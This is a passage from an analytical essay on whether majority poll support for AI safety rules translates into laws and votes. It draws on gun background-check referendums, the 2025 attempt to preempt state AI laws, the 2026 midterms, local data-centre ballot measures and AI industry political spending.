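There is little evidence that individual specialists reversed their positions. For companies, the evidence best supports the explanation based on enforcement and cost. They accepted duties to publish their plans and report incidents more readily than duties that could block a release or make them liable for a disaster. Audits fall in between, because their cost depends on what the auditor has to examine. The Illinois version checks whether a company follows its own framework, and two large developers endorsed it. A bill requiring an independent auditor to approve each model before release would be a much better test of the 98% agreement in 2023.

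## Does public support in polls turn into votes and laws?

Public support of 80% for AI safety rules may not be enough to produce a law, since proposals on other issues have failed with even more support. In April 2013 the US Senate rejected a plan to require background checks on people buying guns at gun shows and online, although polls put support at about 90%. President Obama, quoted in LSE (2013), asked how something could "have 90% support and yet not happen."

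Politicians may have ignored the public. Ballot measures help test this explanation because citizens vote on the law themselves.

### Background checks on the ballot

Between 2014 and 2016, voters in four states decided whether to extend background checks on gun sales or, in California, to require them for ammunition. Nate Cohn of The New York Times compared the results with the support that a statistical model estimated for each state from national polls. *National Polls, State Ballots Measure Different 'Public Opinions'* (Moore, 2022) gives the figures.

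| State | Support implied by national polls | Vote in favour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada (2016) | 86% | 50% | 36 points |
| Maine (2016) | 83% | 48% | 35 points |
| California (2016) | 91% | 63% | 28 points |
| Washington (2014) | 81% | 59% | 22 points |

Maine's measure failed by 394,157 votes to 366,770, according to the legislative history of the Maine State Legislature's *An Act To Require Background Checks for Gun Sales*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gun-control initiatives pass in West Coast states. Why not in Maine?* reports that Nevada's passed by fewer than 10,000 votes out of 1.1 million. If the model was right about Maine and the same people voted, at least 42% of the supporters (35 out of 83) must have voted no.

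Polls about the measures themselves also missed the result in Maine. Fortune (2016) reported on election day that polls suggested all four gun-related measures on state ballots would pass, but Maine's failed.

Cohn concluded that supporters of gun control might have a problem with voters and not just with politicians. Moore instead blames the polls, arguing that pollsters push people to answer and don't ask how much they care, so a figure like 86% mixes firm opinions with ones made up on the spot. Cohn had acknowledged much of this. Both explanations imply that a legislator shouldn't treat 86% as a forecast, but they differ on whether a better poll could have predicted the result. If Moore is right, a poll that separated strong from weak support would have come closer. Verasight's questions on AI rules do separate the two.

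### How well polls predict other referendums

Background checks are an extreme case. The American Prospect (2011) compared 438 poll questions about state ballot measures between 2003 and 2010 with the results, and found an average error of 7.8 percentage points in either direction. With an error of that size, a measure polling at 80% would still be comfortably ahead, but one polling at 55% could lose. The gaps on background checks were roughly three to five times as large, partly because Cohn started from national questions about a general idea, whereas the 438 questions concerned measures already heading for a vote. Most polls on AI safety also ask about general ideas.

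*Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (Morris, 2021) describes a broader study, in which Jonathan Robinson, Christopher Warshaw and John Sides compared votes on statewide ballot measures since 1958 with modelled public opinion. They used national polls to estimate how opinion varies with traits such as education and race, then applied those estimates to each state's population. Measures with more support in the model generally won more votes, and the errors did not favour liberals or conservatives overall. But popular proposals did worse than the model implied, and unpopular ones did better.

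Morris attributes this to status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. That fits the popular proposals but not the unpopular ones. A reluctance to change the law should have lowered the vote for both. Confusion would explain the pattern better. Suppose that one voter in five misunderstands a measure and in effect votes at random. A proposal with 80% support would then get

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%

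and one with 20% support would get 26%, so both would move towards the middle. Differences between the adults whom pollsters interview and the people who turn out to vote could also contribute. Morris points out, however, that the electorate is somewhat more conservative than the adult population, which can't explain why popular conservative proposals underperform too.

*Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* (Robinson, Warshaw and Sides, 2023) also reports experiments that tested status quo bias directly. In 2020, some respondents judged a government-run healthcare system, while others judged "changing from the current system" to one. In 2022, about 6,000 people answered questions on four policies, including background checks and marijuana, and saw either an ordinary poll question, a question that mentioned the status quo, or the language of a ballot measure.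 The researchers concluded that status quo bias probably explained some but not all of the gap between polls and votes, and that its effect did not always go in the expected direction.

A pollster could do the same for AI by telling half the respondents that no federal law currently requires a given test and asking whether they want to change that. Comparing their answers with the other half's would show whether support for a new rule falls when people think of it as a change.

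### Why a large majority can lose

When legislators rather than voters decide, it also matters how many people would vote differently because of the issue. Political scientists call this salience. Suppose 80% of voters support an audit requirement and 10% oppose it, but one in ten supporters would change their vote over it, compared with half of opponents. Those supporters would make up 8% of all voters, and those opponents 5%.

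| | Share of voters | Would change their vote | Votes at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 80% | 1 in 10 | 8% |
| Opponents | 10% | 1 in 2 | 5% |
| No opinion | 10% | None | 0% |

A poll shows a 70-point lead for the requirement, with 80% in support and 10% opposed, but a legislator gains at most 3 points in an election by supporting it. If only one in twenty supporters would change their vote over the issue, the legislator risks losing 4% of the vote by opposing the requirement and 5% by supporting it, so opposing it is safer. The two risks are equal when one supporter in sixteen would switch.

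The legislator cannot observe these shares. She sees phone calls, donations and endorsements, and more of these come from people with a strong interest in an issue. A company that would have to pay for audits knows exactly what it would lose, while a voter who would benefit from a slightly lower risk of an accident has little reason to follow the bill.

Research on Senate gun votes supports the idea that salience matters. According to VoxEU, voters care about some issues more than others but have only one vote to judge a politician on all of them. Senators who were retiring or held very safe seats did not change how they voted on guns as an election approached. The researchers' model also predicted the defeat of the 2013 proposal. Lobby groups' money can also matter, but this explanation doesn't depend on it.

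Opponents of gun control don't always care more, though. The Trace (2022) reports a poll from that February in which 45% of Republican-leaning voters and 40% of Democratic-leaning ones called gun policy extremely important to their vote. This 5-point gap is much smaller than the one in the example. The number of people who say an issue matters can also be a poor measure of how many would abandon their party over it.

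Party loyalty can affect direct votes too. Cohn noted that the results on background checks looked very similar to the 2016 presidential results, even county by county. Moore found this largely true of California, Nevada and Maine, but not of Washington, where the 2016 gun measure ran 16.9 points ahead of Hillary Clinton. Voters unsure about a measure may have followed their party, although a party's voters also tend to share its views already.

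Campaign spending can help change opinions, but its effect is hard to predict. The gun-control group Everytown spent nearly $11 million on the Nevada measure, which barely passed. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million on a successful California measure that exempted them from treating their drivers as employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026).

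### The attempt to ban state AI laws

The clearest match between polls on AI and a decision in Congress involved a budget bill provision that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The House of Representatives narrowly passed the bill on 22 May 2025. Overriding state law with a federal rule is called preemption.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that was campaigning against the ban, then commissioned the polling firm Echelon Insights to survey 1,022 voters. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed including the ban in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. In the same poll, 81% agreed with a leading statement that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The 59% figure is more useful because it comes from a question about the provision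 itself.

The Senate considered the ban separately and removed it before President Trump signed the budget into law that July. This matched the poll, but the House had passed the ban a few weeks earlier, and there is no reason to think it was much more popular then. House members were voting on an entire budget, and Republicans who disliked the ban may have had stronger reasons to support the rest.

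Senators could also have rejected the ban for reasons unrelated to polls. Common Sense Media itself objected first that a ban on state laws was not a budget matter, and also that the ban infringed states' rights. Someone who wanted very little AI regulation could have accepted both arguments.

Supporters of preemption tried again in September 2025, when Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a temporary moratorium on state AI laws, as Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports. That autumn, supporters also pushed to add a ban to a must-pass defence spending bill. Demand Progress organised a coalition of more than 250 groups against preemption and commissioned a poll of 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November.

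Demand Progress's release reported that 70% of Democrats and 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to oppose a preemption bill. Common Dreams reported that 56% and 62%, respectively, wanted the party's two leaders in Congress to work to block the policy. If these figures came from separate questions, the gap could mean that more people want a politician to oppose something than want them to make blocking it a priority.

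In the same poll, 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said they would be less likely to support a Democrat in Congress who backed preemption. These figures don't belong in the "would change their vote" column above, because "less likely" can mean anything from slight disappointment to a firm decision, and respondents had just heard about an issue they might not think about on election day.

States continued to pass AI laws, including Illinois' audit requirement in July 2026. But in late October, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) still described a legal fight over preemption, or whether the states or Washington would regulate AI.

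### Did AI decide votes in the 2026 midterms?

The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. Polls differed widely on how much AI affected the result. According to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek event a week after the election that AI came last among the issues driving votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

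The polls measured different things. When people rate issues one at a time, they can call all of them important. HeadTopics' *Exit Polls Reveal Economy And Affordability Driven Democratic Victory* gives the same 56% for data centres alongside 89% for affordability and 74% for the war with Iran. These add up to 219%, so voters considered an average of about 2.2 of the three issues crucial or major. When voters had to name the single most important issue, 39% chose the economy, 32% the state of democracy and 14% immigration, leaving 15% for everything else.

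Polls from before the election had similar results. In a September Marquette survey, described in Mundo Now's *2026 Midterm Election Polls Show Democrats Leading* (2026), the five most common answers were inflation, the economy, the Iran war, Medicare and Social Security, and healthcare. Together they accounted for 79%.

The 1% figure probably understates AI's influence, because someone worried about electricity prices may have blamed data centres and still chosen the cost of living as their main issue. The 56% figure almost certainly overstates it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area, yet Republicans voted predominantly for Republican candidates. For most of them, opposition to data centres evidently didn't outweigh party loyalty.

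Democrats may still have gained from the issue. HeadTopics reports that two-thirds of voters who called data centres a crucial or major factor voted Democratic. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) presents an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of local data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. They were still more inclined to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But this doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote, because some people may have turned against data centres after Democratic candidates criticised them or Trump defended them.

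Individual races are also inconclusive. Sherrod Brown made opposition to data centres central to his campaign and won a Senate seat in Ohio. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

Even if data centres did move votes, people opposed them mostly for reasons other than the risks that testing and audits are meant to reduce. Asked in the August survey to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in several states, said voters felt the world was slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing. That mood could help a candidate who promises to regulate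 AI, but a legislator can't infer from it which safety practice to require.

### What happened when people voted on data centres

Voters also decided on data centres directly, and opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests across ten states. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction. Other trackers counted different numbers of contests, up to 47 in WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026), but all found almost the same one-sided result.

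The table includes some of these votes and two from earlier in the year.

| Place | What voters decided | Vote against development or for limits |
|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin (April) | Voter approval for large tax-financed development districts | 66% |
| Monterey Park, California (June) | Permanent ban | Over 86% |
| Trenton, Ohio | Ban above 25 megawatts | 80% |
| Sunbury, Ohio | Ban on large facilities | 79% |
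| Upper Sandusky, Ohio | Ban within the city | Nearly 77% |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Four zoning changes to allow data centres | About 80% against each |

The Port Washington result comes from Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026), the Monterey Park result from Inside Towers' *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban*, and the Trenton and Sunbury results from WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

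Opposition to data centres was at least as strong in the November votes as in the polls, whereas polls had overstated support for background checks. Across the November measures, 77% of voters rejected data centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In the August survey, 65% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. A September poll of 37 swing districts found 63% against and 28% in favour, or 69% against among those with an opinion, according to Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants*. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports opposition of 72% in a September Quinnipiac poll and 75% in an August survey by the news site Heatmap.

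These votes are not a fair test of the national polls, because the places that voted were not typical. Citizens' petitions produced more than half of the measures, so opponents were often already organised. Some of the towns also faced a specific project. A similar vote in a randomly chosen town might have been closer.

Several features of these measures also favoured the winning side. A ban on data centres changes the law but keeps the neighbourhood as it is, so status quo bias could increase support for it. Voters could picture the noise and the electricity bill without understanding how AI works. About 80% of voters opposed development in both Trenton, where that meant voting yes, and Wilmington, where it meant voting no. This suggests they understood the measures and weren't just voting no to any change.

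The strength of the opposing campaigns is less clear. Data Center Resistance, a group cited by Mother Jones, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 nationwide. If so, their spending had very little effect. But Governing reports that the ban in Monterey Park faced no formal opposition because the developer had already withdrawn.

Many of the measures were also milder than the headlines implied. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that several applied only above a threshold, such as 25 megawatts, or for a limited period, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that are already approved.

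The only vote that favoured development was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects, including data centres. The requirement was more like a safety-testing law than a ban is, because it would have added a step before approval without prohibiting anything. The result is a reason not to assume that a public which votes for bans will also vote for reviews. But it can't show that voters prefer bans to procedures, because it comes from a single small town and the requirement would have covered other industries too.

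Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had approved a project for Meta. But no member of Congress is known to have lost a seat specifically for opposing AI safety tests.

No electorate appears to have voted on whether to require tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Two initiatives proposed in California would have created state watchdogs to check, among other things, that companies released advanced models securely. They would have needed hundreds of thousands of signatures, which typically cost millions of dollars to collect. Alexander Oldham, who proposed the initiatives and had no campaign experience, withdrew them in February 2026. He blamed pressure from OpenAI, which had asked a state watchdog to investigate his connections, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI*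 (2026).

Common Sense Media and OpenAI had the resources for a serious attempt at a ballot measure. They first planned competing California measures on protecting children from chatbots, and OpenAI's largely repeated existing law. In January 2026 they merged the two into one proposal, which included independent audits for child-safety risks and needed 546,651 signatures to reach the November ballot. The negotiation showed how a company can influence what the public gets to vote on.

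### Money from the AI industry

AI companies' investors and executives tried to influence the midterms mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. The best known, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and several Silicon Valley investors. It supported candidates in both parties and reported raising $125 million in the second half of that year. Supporters of stricter rules also had well-funded groups. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) put total spending by super PACs tied to OpenAI or Anthropic at more than $55 million by October 2026.

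Most of this money went into primaries, where parties choose their candidates. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised by HR NEWS, found that the two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept concluded that the networks cut back once the public's views on data centres and AI became clear. The industry's money did help to defeat one of its targets.

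There may be other reasons for concentrating on primaries. Fewer people vote in them, so the same advertising budget reaches a larger share of the electorate, and in many districts the majority party's nominee is safe in the general election. Whatever the reason, so little AI money was spent on the general election that it was a poor test of whether such money can defeat public opinion.

In a poll for Guardrails Action, a group that wants strong AI regulation, about three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI super PACs. A legislator could reasonably fear an attack ad based on that finding. But the question has the same weakness as the one on preemption, because respondents didn't have to give up a candidate they otherwise preferred.

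### Blocking is easier than passing

Polls on AI have matched outcomes better when the public opposed something than when it supported a new rule. The Senate removed the unpopular ban on state AI laws, and towns blocked data centres. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, 71% of voters supported a testing bill, but that autumn the most specific commitment to outside auditing at the federal level was still a voluntary accord. A week after the midterms, Nick Penniman of the reform group Issue One was still calling for a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before release.

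This difference doesn't necessarily mean that legislators pay more attention to opposition. A federal bill typically has to get through a committee and a vote in each chamber and then obtain the president's signature. If it had a 70% chance at each of these five steps, independently of the others, its chance of becoming law would be

0.7^5 ≈ 17%

A bill's opponents need to block it only once, and most bills fail whatever the public thinks of them. A forecast that an unpopular bill will fail is therefore usually right, even if polls have no influence. The failure of the proposed ban on state AI laws is more informative than most because the ban had already passed the House.

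The record in the states is mixed. SB 1047 failed despite majority support in most polls, while narrower bills later became law. Polls could show that voters wanted rules, but not how much of a bill would be enacted.

There are also very few cases. Congress has made one clear decision on an AI proposal that pollsters had asked about in detail, and the states have decided on only a handful of frontier AI bills. The 41 local contests add little because they were about buildings and took place on the same day in the same political climate, nearly half of them in Ohio.

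The Congress elected in November 2026 does not take office until January 2027. Survey researchers argue in Talking Points Memo that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to put AI regulation on their agenda. To pass a law, they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. The exit polls also gave them a stronger reason to start with the cost of living.
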